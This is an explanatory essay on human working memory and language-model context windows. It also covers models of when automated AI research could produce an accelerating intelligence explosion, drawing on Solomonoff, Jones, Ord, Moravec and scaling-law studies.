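Better methods can therefore partly substitute for a larger working memory. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. It would let a mind perceive two differently written programs for the same sequence of numbers as the same thing, much as people see a blue object as blue under yellow or red light. Such a mind might need only one chunk of working memory for code that a human programmer has to track as many separate lines.

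### Memory and intelligence in people

People with more working memory reason better, as we would expect if working memory limits what people can think. Psychologists measure its capacity with complex span tests. In one, the reading span test, a person reads several sentences aloud and then recalls the last word of each in order. The reading makes it harder to remember the words just by repeating them. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, is usually tested with pattern puzzles.

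Researchers disagree about how strongly working memory correlates with intelligence. In a 2005 issue of *Psychological Bulletin*, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues put its correlation with general intelligence at 0.48. In the same issue, two groups replied with analyses of fluid intelligence that tried to remove effects specific to individual tests. Michael Kane and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.72, and Klaus Oberauer and colleagues at 0.85. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so across these estimates the shared variation ranges from about a quarter to nearly three quarters.

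Storage may explain little of the link between working memory and fluid intelligence. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) describes a 2002 experiment in which Andrew Conway and colleagues tried to separate storage from the control of attention. They gave people complex span tests and simple ones, in which people only had to repeat a list of words. They then statistically removed what the two kinds of test shared, which should be mostly storage. The remainder, which they took to be control of attention, still predicted fluid intelligence with a coefficient of 0.60. Neither simple storage nor processing speed made a reliable separate contribution to the prediction.

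In 2019 Gidon Frischkorn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their data, people with faster reactions had higher intelligence scores and larger working memories, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.55, while measures of attention control predicted almost nothing. But those measures were only weakly correlated with one another. They may not have captured any common ability, in which case the result is weak evidence about attention.

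Mashburn and colleagues side with attention, and a finding about reaction times supports their view. When a person takes the same reaction test many times, their slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. Gerald Larson and David Alderton found that the correlation was almost twice as large for the slowest responses. If intelligence depended mainly on raw speed, the fastest responses should predict it at least as well. Larson and Alderton attributed the slow responses to lapses of attention or working memory.

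Kovacs and Conway, who report that study in *Process Overlap Theory*, offer a broader explanation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation across a wide set of tests. Brain damage can impair spatial skill and leave verbal skill intact, which is hard to explain if this factor is one general ability behind both. Kovacs and Conway propose instead that each test uses several separate processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, while others, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, are used in nearly every test. In their account, scores on different tests rise and fall together because the tests share these general processes. On this view, a complex span test predicts intelligence because it relies heavily on the same processes, and the "capacity" it measures is mostly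 skill at controlling what stays active in the mind.

### Training that improved only the test

A correlation can't show whether a larger working memory would make people more intelligent, so researchers have tried to enlarge it through training. They most often use the dual n-back, in which a person watches a square move around a grid while hearing a series of letters, and has to notice when either the square's position or the letter matches the one from n steps earlier. The program raises n as the person improves.

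In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that a few weeks of this raised scores on reasoning tests. Later studies mostly failed to confirm the result. Thomas Redick and colleagues gave one group twenty sessions of dual n-back and another twenty sessions of a visual search game. Both groups became much better at what they practised, but neither improved on tests of intelligence. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications and found gains on other memory tasks, but no convincing gain in reasoning when the comparison group had also done some kind of training. *‘DNB’ directory*, an online collection of research on the exercise, lists a 2021 study in which Watrin and colleagues found no sign that even two years of memory training improved intelligence.

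These results are evidence against the idea that raising people's scores on memory tasks makes them more intelligent. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a larger working memory, because the training may not have increased its capacity. Anders Ericsson and colleagues showed that scores can rise without such an increase. Over about twenty months, they had a student known as S.F. practise repeating strings of digits, and he improved from 7 digits to 79. S.F. was a keen runner and had learned to store digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to a record for the mile. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat about six, because he had learned to chunk digits but still had an ordinary working memory.

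A second limitation of the human evidence is that it comes from differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would keep every mental ability and limitation, while the general factor of intelligence would vanish because there was nobody left to compare. Similarly, if everyone could hold exactly four chunks, working memory would have no correlation with intelligence, but it could still stop everyone from understanding some problem. We therefore can't infer from studies of people who hold three or five chunks what a mind that held forty would do.

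The point about attention is probably more useful for AI. If people score high on working memory tests because they are good at keeping relevant information active and ignoring the rest, a system that only stores more may gain little.

### How a context window works

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. For every token in the text, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The value carries information about the token, the key works like a label on it, and the query works like a search term. To process a new token, the model multiplies its query by the key of every token up to that point, which gives each of them a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

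weight of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

It then adds up the values in those proportions. A large model does this dozens of times in parallel in each layer, and later layers can combine what earlier ones picked out.

Reading a text this way means comparing every pair of tokens in it, as in the example of the forty items. A thousand tokens make about half a million pairs, and a million tokens make about 500 billion, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons.

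The model also has to keep the keys and values of everything it has read, or it would need to compute them again for each new token. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 80 layers. For each token, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, which adds up to 163,840 numbers across all layers, or about a third of a megabyte. At the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, the keys and values take up 42 gigabytes. A million tokens would need 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights take up.

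This creates a trade-off between memory and speed. The chip has to read the stored keys and values as well as the weights for each token it writes. At 8 terabytes a second, reading the weights alone would limit this model to about 57 tokens a second, and a million tokens of context would lower that to about 17. Engineers reduce the slowdown by letting different parts of a layer share keys and values, as Llama does, by restricting some layers to recent text, or by compressing older material. Restricting and compressing can both lose a detail that turns out to matter.

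Even so, context windows have grown quickly. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the length of a short article. In 2023, GPT-4 came in versions with about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and Anthropic's Claude reached 100,000. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million in February 2024, enough for some 750,000 words, or several novels. OpenAI and Anthropic sold models with million-token windows in 2025.

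### How much of the window models can use

A model with a million tokens in its context window doesn't have a million chunks in working memory. That much text is about the length of several novels, and models can't reliably relate every sentence in it to every other, nor could a person who had read it.

One reason may lie in the formula for the weights. Suppose only one token matters, and its score is 10 points higher than those of the others, which all score the same. It gets 96 per cent of the weight among a thousand tokens but only 2 per cent among a million, with the rest going to irrelevant text. The problem is less severe in real models, which have many sets of weights and can learn to widen the gaps between scores, but they still need to be better at picking out what matters when the text is longer.

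The easiest test is to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never failed this, even with a million tokens. Earlier models had trouble with much shorter inputs. *Lost in the Middle*, published by Nelson Liu and colleagues in 2023, showed that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the input. With the document in the middle, GPT-3.5 could do worse than with no documents at all.

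Models can easily find a sentence in a long text when the question repeats its words. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues used questions that didn't. The hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden, so the model had to know that the opera house is in Dresden. All the models were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 most scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o was among the best, and its score fell from 99.3 per cent to 69.7.

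Irrelevant text also lowers a model's performance when the model can easily find what it needs. In 2025, researchers at the database company Chroma asked 18 models questions about past conversations, supplying either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did clearly better with only the relevant parts. Later that year, Yufeng Du and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Performance fell by between 14 and 85 per cent as the input grew, although the models could recite the relevant passages. It still fell when blank space replaced the irrelevant text. Length itself seems to cause some of the decline, perhaps because models are trained on far fewer long texts than short ones.

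All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may lose much less. The tests still show that the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to working memory, which depends, as in the complex span tests, on how well a system can use one piece of information while many others are present.

### Memory outside the window

In Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents wrote about two billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window two thousand times. Work on that scale has to rely on external memory, of which there are four main kinds.

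| Method | How information comes back | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model rereads a summary or plan that it wrote earlier | The note omits something that later turns out to matter |
| Retrieval | A search program finds stored passages that resemble a query | The model doesn't know that there is anything to look for |
| Recursion | The model calls copies of itself on parts of the text and combines their answers | The answer depends on details scattered across the parts |
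| Learning after training | The system changes its own weights as it works | New learning damages old skills |

Retrieval failed this way in the first Fermat project. An agent had already proved the hard part of a step without realising it. A search would have found the proof at once, but nobody had a reason to search. An agent that held both the old proof and the unfinished step in working memory might have noticed the connection without searching.

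Recursion can do better than a large context window, even on texts that fit inside the window. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab stored the input as a file that the model could examine by writing short programs, some of which called the model again on a passage. One task was to list all the pairs of entries that met a certain condition in a text of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1 per cent when it read the text in the ordinary way and 58 per cent when it used recursion.

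That result agrees with the arithmetic of the forty items. When a problem consists of pairs and the condition is known in advance, a system can work through it piece by piece, and a small memory with a good procedure does better than a large memory without one. The task would have been quite different if the model had had to find out which condition was interesting.

Learning after training is the least developed of the four and the closest to what people do. After a month on a problem, a researcher has new chunks, as S.F. had his running times, and can fit more of the problem into the same four places. An ordinary language model's weights are fixed, so its notes can grow from session to session, but it reads them with the same concepts each time. *Titans*, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described at the end of 2024, includes a small network that keeps adjusting its weights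 while the model reads, and changes them most when the text is surprising. They ran it on inputs of more than two million tokens, but tested mainly whether it could find and use facts in long texts, which falls short of forming the concepts a researcher would need.

### The person with the paper tape

Some people think external memory removes the limit altogether. Floyd claims that every leap in human intelligence has come from storing things outside the head. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* includes a stronger claim, the "General Intelligence Theorem", that any human-level mind can think anything thinkable. The idea comes from computer science, where a very simple machine with an unlimited tape can carry out any computation that a larger computer can. A person with a pen and enough paper can do whatever that machine does.

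To answer this, Yudkowsky devised the case of the immortal person who simulates von Neumann on paper tape. The person never understands linear algebra, because the useful representations are on the tape and not in the person's brain. He adds that an immortal mouse would also be universal in the computer scientist's sense, but nobody expects it to do much mathematics.

The argument is convincing about understanding but less so about research. Someone who wants a theorem proved needn't care whether the proof comes from the person or from the simulated von Neumann. The person and the tape together would produce real mathematics, so in principle external memory makes up for a small working memory.

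But the simulation would be extremely slow. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each is active a hundred times a second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought takes about 10¹⁶ steps. At one step a second, the person would need more than 300 million years. Someone else must also supply the simulation first, because a person who can't understand linear algebra could hardly have written a program that does.

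The first difficulty is much milder for language models, since they can reread a page of notes in well under a second. The second applies to them more directly. A model can use notes and recursion to carry out a procedure too large for its window, but it still has to think of the procedure, and the notes help with that only if the right ones are in view at the right moment. No one knows how often research depends on such moments. Wiles's research did at least once, when an approach he had discarded turned out to fill the gap in his proof.

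### An experiment nobody has published

No published study isolates the effect of working memory on research output, in people or in AI systems. The human studies measure test scores. The long-context tests measure how well a model answers questions about a text, which is a small part of research. Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't isolate the effect either, because the newer ones have better training and methods as well as longer context windows.

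The experiment would be fairly simple for an AI company to run. It could take one model, restrict it to windows of, say, 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens, and give each version the same research projects. The versions would need equal compute budgets, because a longer context takes more compute per token, and each should run both with and without external notes. If the notes closed the gap between the versions, the benefit of extra memory would be roughly the time saved on rereading. If a gap remained on problems with many interacting parts, however long the versions with smaller windows worked, that would be the first direct evidence that memory changes what a system can discover.

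Forecasts of an intelligence explosion currently lack such a number. For example, the calculation with 30 copies running at 30 times human speed has a term for copies and a term for speed, but none for memory.

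## When do such gains feed back and accelerate?

A gain in speed, size or numbers makes research faster once. Progress keeps speeding up only if the faster research produces another gain in less time than the last one took. Each gain makes the researchers more productive, but it also uses up an idea and leaves the harder ones. A little algebra shows which effect is larger.

### Researchers who speed themselves up

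Suppose AI systems do all the research on making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. They take two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so if each doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years, approaches four years, so in theory computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years.

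The philosopher Toby Ord gives the argument in this form in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and credits it to Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff's original version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is a little different in that the machines become cheaper rather than faster. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial scientists, who make prices fall faster, so the same budget then buys more of them.

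If the first year's budget buys machines equal to the entire human community of computer scientists, his equations reach infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. A hundredfold smaller budget therefore makes the time less than five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. His weakest assumption was that a fixed number of researchers could keep halving the cost of computing every four years forever.

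### When each doubling takes more work

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data.

The symbol β (beta) measures how fast this happens. Each doubling of speed needs 2^β times as much work as the one before. But the researchers also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^β / 2, or 2^(β − 1), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the later ones go as follows.

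| β | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinity after 4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | infinity after 6.8 years |
| 1 | twice | 2, 2, 2, 2 | a steady pace for ever |
| 2 | four times | 2, 4, 8, 16 | ever slower progress |

So progress can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty. In this simple case, the threshold is β = 1.

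### The Jones equation

Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the one from the comparison of speed with copies, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

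growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology improves. Jones argued that modern economies had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept rising.

Now let AI systems do the research. If *C* is the amount of computing power available to run them, the AI workforce is *L* = *C* × *A*, because software that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

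growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The growth rate therefore rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is usually written as *r* = λ/β > 1.

This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Total effort means everything researchers have put in since the field began, so a hundred people working for two years count the same as two hundred working for one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use a numerical example to explain why the threshold for acceleration is 1. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of this output is added to the input. The input then grows by 2 units,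 or 1 per cent. Once it has reached 400 units, 1 per cent growth takes 4 new units, which requires an output of 40. If output has exactly doubled, growth stays at 1 per cent, and if it has more than doubled, growth speeds up.

They give the human population as an example of *r* above 1. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also invented better ways of farming it.

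The letter *r* has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent of *A* once AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. Both quantities are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values generally differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for instance, λ/β is 3 and Ord's exponent is 1.4.

### Where the gains go

The step *L* = *C* × *A* assumes that developers use every gain in efficiency to run more copies. They could instead run the same number of AI researchers faster. In that case λ would no longer matter, and the loop would accelerate whenever β was below 1, as in the table, provided that experiments could keep up with the faster researchers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, putting the gains into copies makes each doubling take 15 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows. If the gains go into speed instead, each doubling takes 13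 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought to his paper that making a machine larger could help even more. He preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room, because the parts of one large machine wouldn't have to put everything into words for each other. He therefore expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to do much more than *n* times as much science. In the equation, λ would then be above 1 for size, and a loop could accelerate even if β were also somewhat above 1. He had no measurements to support this, and language models' trouble with long texts is a reason to doubt that greater capacity brings such gains automatically.

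The equation also measures thinking power as a number of identical researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord argues that because *A* measures only efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would bring greater returns.

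### How soon is an explosion?

Progress accelerates if λ > β, but this condition doesn't show how soon the acceleration would matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the timing for a growth law of the same shape in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He showed that a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its own value raised to the power 1 + 1/*n* reaches infinity at time *n*. The quantity takes longer to reach infinity as the exponent falls towards 1, but it still does so in finite time for any exponent above 1.

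For the loop above, 1/*n* is λ − β. Suppose a technology starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year. It reaches infinity after about 1.4 years if λ exceeds β by 1, about 14 years if the margin is 0.1, and about 144 years if it is 0.01. An *r* only slightly above 1 therefore means slow acceleration, which some other change would probably interrupt long before it became dramatic.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) shows how modest returns can combine. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which he judged "surely too optimistic". He then assumed only that each computer's power grows in proportion to the world's knowledge. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, this gives ordinary exponential growth. But if the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge,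 their combined power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. Neither better computers nor more of them would be enough alone. The model proves little about AI because it ignores that new ideas get harder to find, but it suggests that estimating the return on speed alone, or on copies alone, could miss an explosion.

### Adding up the loops

In a real company, an improvement can feed back into research by several routes, and Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that covers all of them. The rule uses elasticities, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. To apply it, you draw an arrow from each input to what it affects and write the elasticity beside it. You then multiply the elasticities along every loop from the present level of efficiency to the pace of further improvement, add up the products, and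 compare the total with 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency does two things:

- It raises the pace of improvement directly by 0.3 per cent, because researchers can build on the new methods. This loop contributes 0.3.
- It makes AI systems 0.8 per cent more capable, and every 1 per cent of extra capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.5 per cent. This loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

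The total is 0.7, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, the 0.5 would rise to 1, the total would be 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and progress would accelerate. At a total of exactly 1, growth would be exponential.

The Jones equation is a special case of the general rule. Its direct loop contributes 1 − β. The loop through AI labour adds λ, because 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more AI researchers, who raise the pace by λ per cent. The total, 1 − β + λ, is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The general rule can be applied without knowing the exact formula by which people, AI systems and chips combine to produce research. It requires only the elasticities, which a company could try to measure.

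Because the rule multiplies the elasticities along each loop, one weak arrow makes the whole loop weak. The elasticities can also change as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part dominates. If training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, training would become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved procedure needed no computing power at all. The total might be well above 1 at the start of such a spurt and below 1 by the end.

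Feedback loops can also run between companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. This number compares how much further progress an improvement causes with how much harder that progress has become, and in the simple case above it equals λ/β. For example, each improvement at one of two competing companies might lead to 0.7 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, perhaps through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside a single company could miss the combined effect.

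### Automation is neither enough nor strictly necessary

Replacing every human researcher with AI completes the feedback loop, because research labour then grows with efficiency. This doesn't change how much researchers duplicate one another's work or how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Before automation, efficiency doubles every twelve months because companies keep hiring. Full automation then makes research ten times faster, and hiring stops. The next doubling takes 1.2 months, but every later one takes 1.4 times as long as the one before: 1.7 months, 2.4, 3.4, 4.8, 6.8, 9.6, and then 13.6. The first seven doublings take two and a half years instead of seven, but the eighth is slower than it would have been under human researchers. Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow fails in this case, even though machines design better machines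 at every step.

Progress can accelerate while people still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a case in which AI never takes over every research task, but the share left to people keeps shrinking. In this model, progress accelerates permanently only if two conditions both hold.

The efficiency condition is that AI labour must grow faster than ideas get harder to find. The capability condition concerns the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times faster, much as in Amdahl's law. That limit rises to twenty times if their share falls to a twentieth. (The paper's limits are higher because it assumes that more of one task can partly make up for less of another.) For acceleration to last, the limit must also rise faster than ideas get harder to find.

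Efficiency gains and the ability to do new tasks cannot replace each other. If AI systems become more efficient but learn no new tasks, the remaining human work slows overall progress. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks.

### The loop through the economy

The argument so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. In practice, AI companies sell access to their models, spend the revenue on chips, and use the chips to train and run better models. When AI revenue pays for the chips, growth in the chip supply becomes part of the feedback.

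An ordinary economy has a weaker version of this loop. Part of the income from factories pays for more factories, but money can't create more workers to run them, so each new factory adds less than the last. AI could remove this limit by letting money buy labour in the form of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback together, in which research in one field helps research in others and output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if their combined strength outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

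*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same four economists, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in computer hardware research would move the economy about ten times as far towards an explosion as automating a task in final goods production, because ideas have been getting harder to find much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

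The 13 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that no task is a bottleneck. In the model, plentiful, cheap AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on the rest. If it can't, a growing AI workforce adds less and less, and growth fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. The economists also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to grow dramatically, which agrees with Moravec's formula.

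In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own, because discovering the same idea twice adds nothing, unlike building a second identical factory, which can produce as much as the first.

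When several loops run at once, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add their values of *r*. A software loop with an *r* of 0.7 and a chip loop with an *r* of 0.5 would together reach 1.2. But the values are probably correlated. If more intelligence helps research very little, all the loops will be weak, so adding a second loop protects less against a wrong estimate of the first than it seems to.

### Progress comes in steps

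All these equations treat progress as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately helping with the next one. AI systems improve in steps, because a new model can't help with research until developers have finished training it. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI may be long enough to change the outcome.

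Suppose each new model takes three months, and each round increases ability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, then to more than 10 trillion after the sixth round, at eighteen months. If ability grew continuously under the same law, it would become infinite in a finite time. With three-month rounds, it remains finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds can have taken place. Ability could become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time.

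Ord proves that this kind of growth happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The generation times add up to a finite total.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many stages.
- **The gains add up to an infinite total.** Ord calls this the boundlessness condition. The gains may even shrink from round to round, as long as their sum has no upper limit.

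Even an extreme success on one condition can't make up for a narrow failure on the other.

| Length of round *n*, in years | Effect of each round on ability *A* | Does *A* grow without bound in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, every time | adds A² | No |
| 1/*n* | multiplies *A* by 2^A | No |
| 1/2^n | adds 1 | Yes, after 1 year |
| 1/n^1.01 | adds 1/*n* | Yes, after about 100 years |

In the second row, the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. They shorten too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. A million rounds take about 14 years, and the total has no upper limit. The last row's gains are tiny and shrinking, but it still reaches infinity in a finite time because its rounds shorten very slightly faster.

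The doubling times used earlier can obscure this difference. In the three-month example, the sixth round multiplies ability by more than three million, which is nearly 22 doublings, or one every four days. The doubling time falls towards zero even though each generation still takes three months. Solomonoff's argument, as Ord retells it, still holds when progress comes in steps, because the time between computer generations keeps halving.

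Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. More efficient algorithms could shorten a training run considerably, but they probably couldn't keep shortening it indefinitely.

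Growth can still be fast if there is a lower limit on the time each generation of AI systems takes. If each generation is 50 per cent better than the last and takes a year, AI systems become 1.5 times as good each year. If AI research cuts that time to one month and can cut it no further, they become about 130 times as good each year. This is still exponential growth, but at a much higher rate, and people living through it would find it hard to distinguish from an explosion.

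Burtsev reaches a similar limit from a different model. A delay before an improvement feeds back into research doesn't change whether the loop accelerates, but it limits how fast the effect can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or about fivefold a year, however many researchers and chips a company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

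### The phases that Ord expects

If each round improves AI by roughly the same proportion, Ord finds the following course plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work and shortens each round. The growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Progress is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
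4. AI approaches some upper limit on ability or efficiency, and the curve flattens.

On this account, progress accelerates only in the second phase, and the acceleration ends because the rounds can't get any shorter, perhaps long before AI approaches an upper limit. Models that reach infinity could fit the second phase quite well and then fail. How much AI improves in the third phase depends on how far away the upper limit is, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of feedback.

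This analysis depends heavily on the assumption of equal proportional gains. If the proportional gains grew with each round, growth could stay faster than exponential after the rounds had stopped getting shorter, as in the three-month example. If they shrank, the third phase might hardly exist.

### What a measurement today could show

A company that measures a total elasticity above 1 can conclude that an explosion is under way only if the elasticity stays the same, as it does in the Jones equation with fixed λ and β.

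An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date. Moravec's 2003 note contains a counterexample, in which a quantity *x* grows at the rate *x* × (1 + log *x*). The elasticity is always above 1, so this counts as self-sustaining acceleration. But the elasticity falls towards 1 as *x* grows, and *x* stays finite at every date. By the time *x* has grown a millionfold, the elasticity is about 1.07. If it stayed at 1.07, *x* would reach infinity at a finite date, so measuring 1.07 at that moment wouldn't show which of the two processes was under way. Ord suggests that such a law might arise if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

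*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that whether growth becomes infinite depends on its entire future path, since faster growth in one stretch can make up for slow growth in another. An elasticity above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 is limited evidence against it. Even growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would not become infinite if the monthly rate simply kept rising by ten points.

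Measurement error makes this worse when *r* is near 1. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.4 gives 0.8, but estimates of how much researchers duplicate one another's work are rarely precise enough to distinguish between these two values of λ.

Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale can't turn finite growth into infinite growth or the reverse, but that doesn't help much with real systems, which nobody expects to reach infinity.

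The speed of progress alone is an even poorer guide. In Burtsev's model, more staff and more chips can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification, while a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary growth for some time. To tell the difference, researchers would need to track improvements over several generations of models and measure how much each improvement helped produce the next, and how much harder the next was to find. Ord suggests tracking generation time as well, and says governments could require the leading companies to report it.

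## What do the records of training compute and data show?

Yudkowsky sketches an "intelligence fizzle" in which reinvested thinking soon yields almost nothing, because performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put into it. An AI system that spent an amount of work *w* on improving itself would gain log(*w*). If it reinvested the gain, it would have *w* + log(*w*) to spend and would reach log(*w* + log(*w*)).

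If *w* is a million, performance after the first round is 13.8, using natural logarithms. Adding 13.8 to a million and taking the logarithm again raises performance by about 0.00001, and a third round adds far less, so under these assumptions self-improvement is over after one step.

The claim about logarithms fits the record in AI, where developers have long needed several times the computing power for each similar-looking gain. The argument's weak point is reinvestment, because it adds 13.8 units of performance to a million units of work as if both were measured in the same units.

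### Scaling laws

During pre-training, developers judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 50 per cent, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 10 per cent the loss is about 2.3, and at 100 per cent it is zero. The model's overall loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over a long text it was not trained on.

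In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute *C* grew:

loss ∝ 1 / *C*^0.05

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). This is close to the assumption in the fizzle argument.

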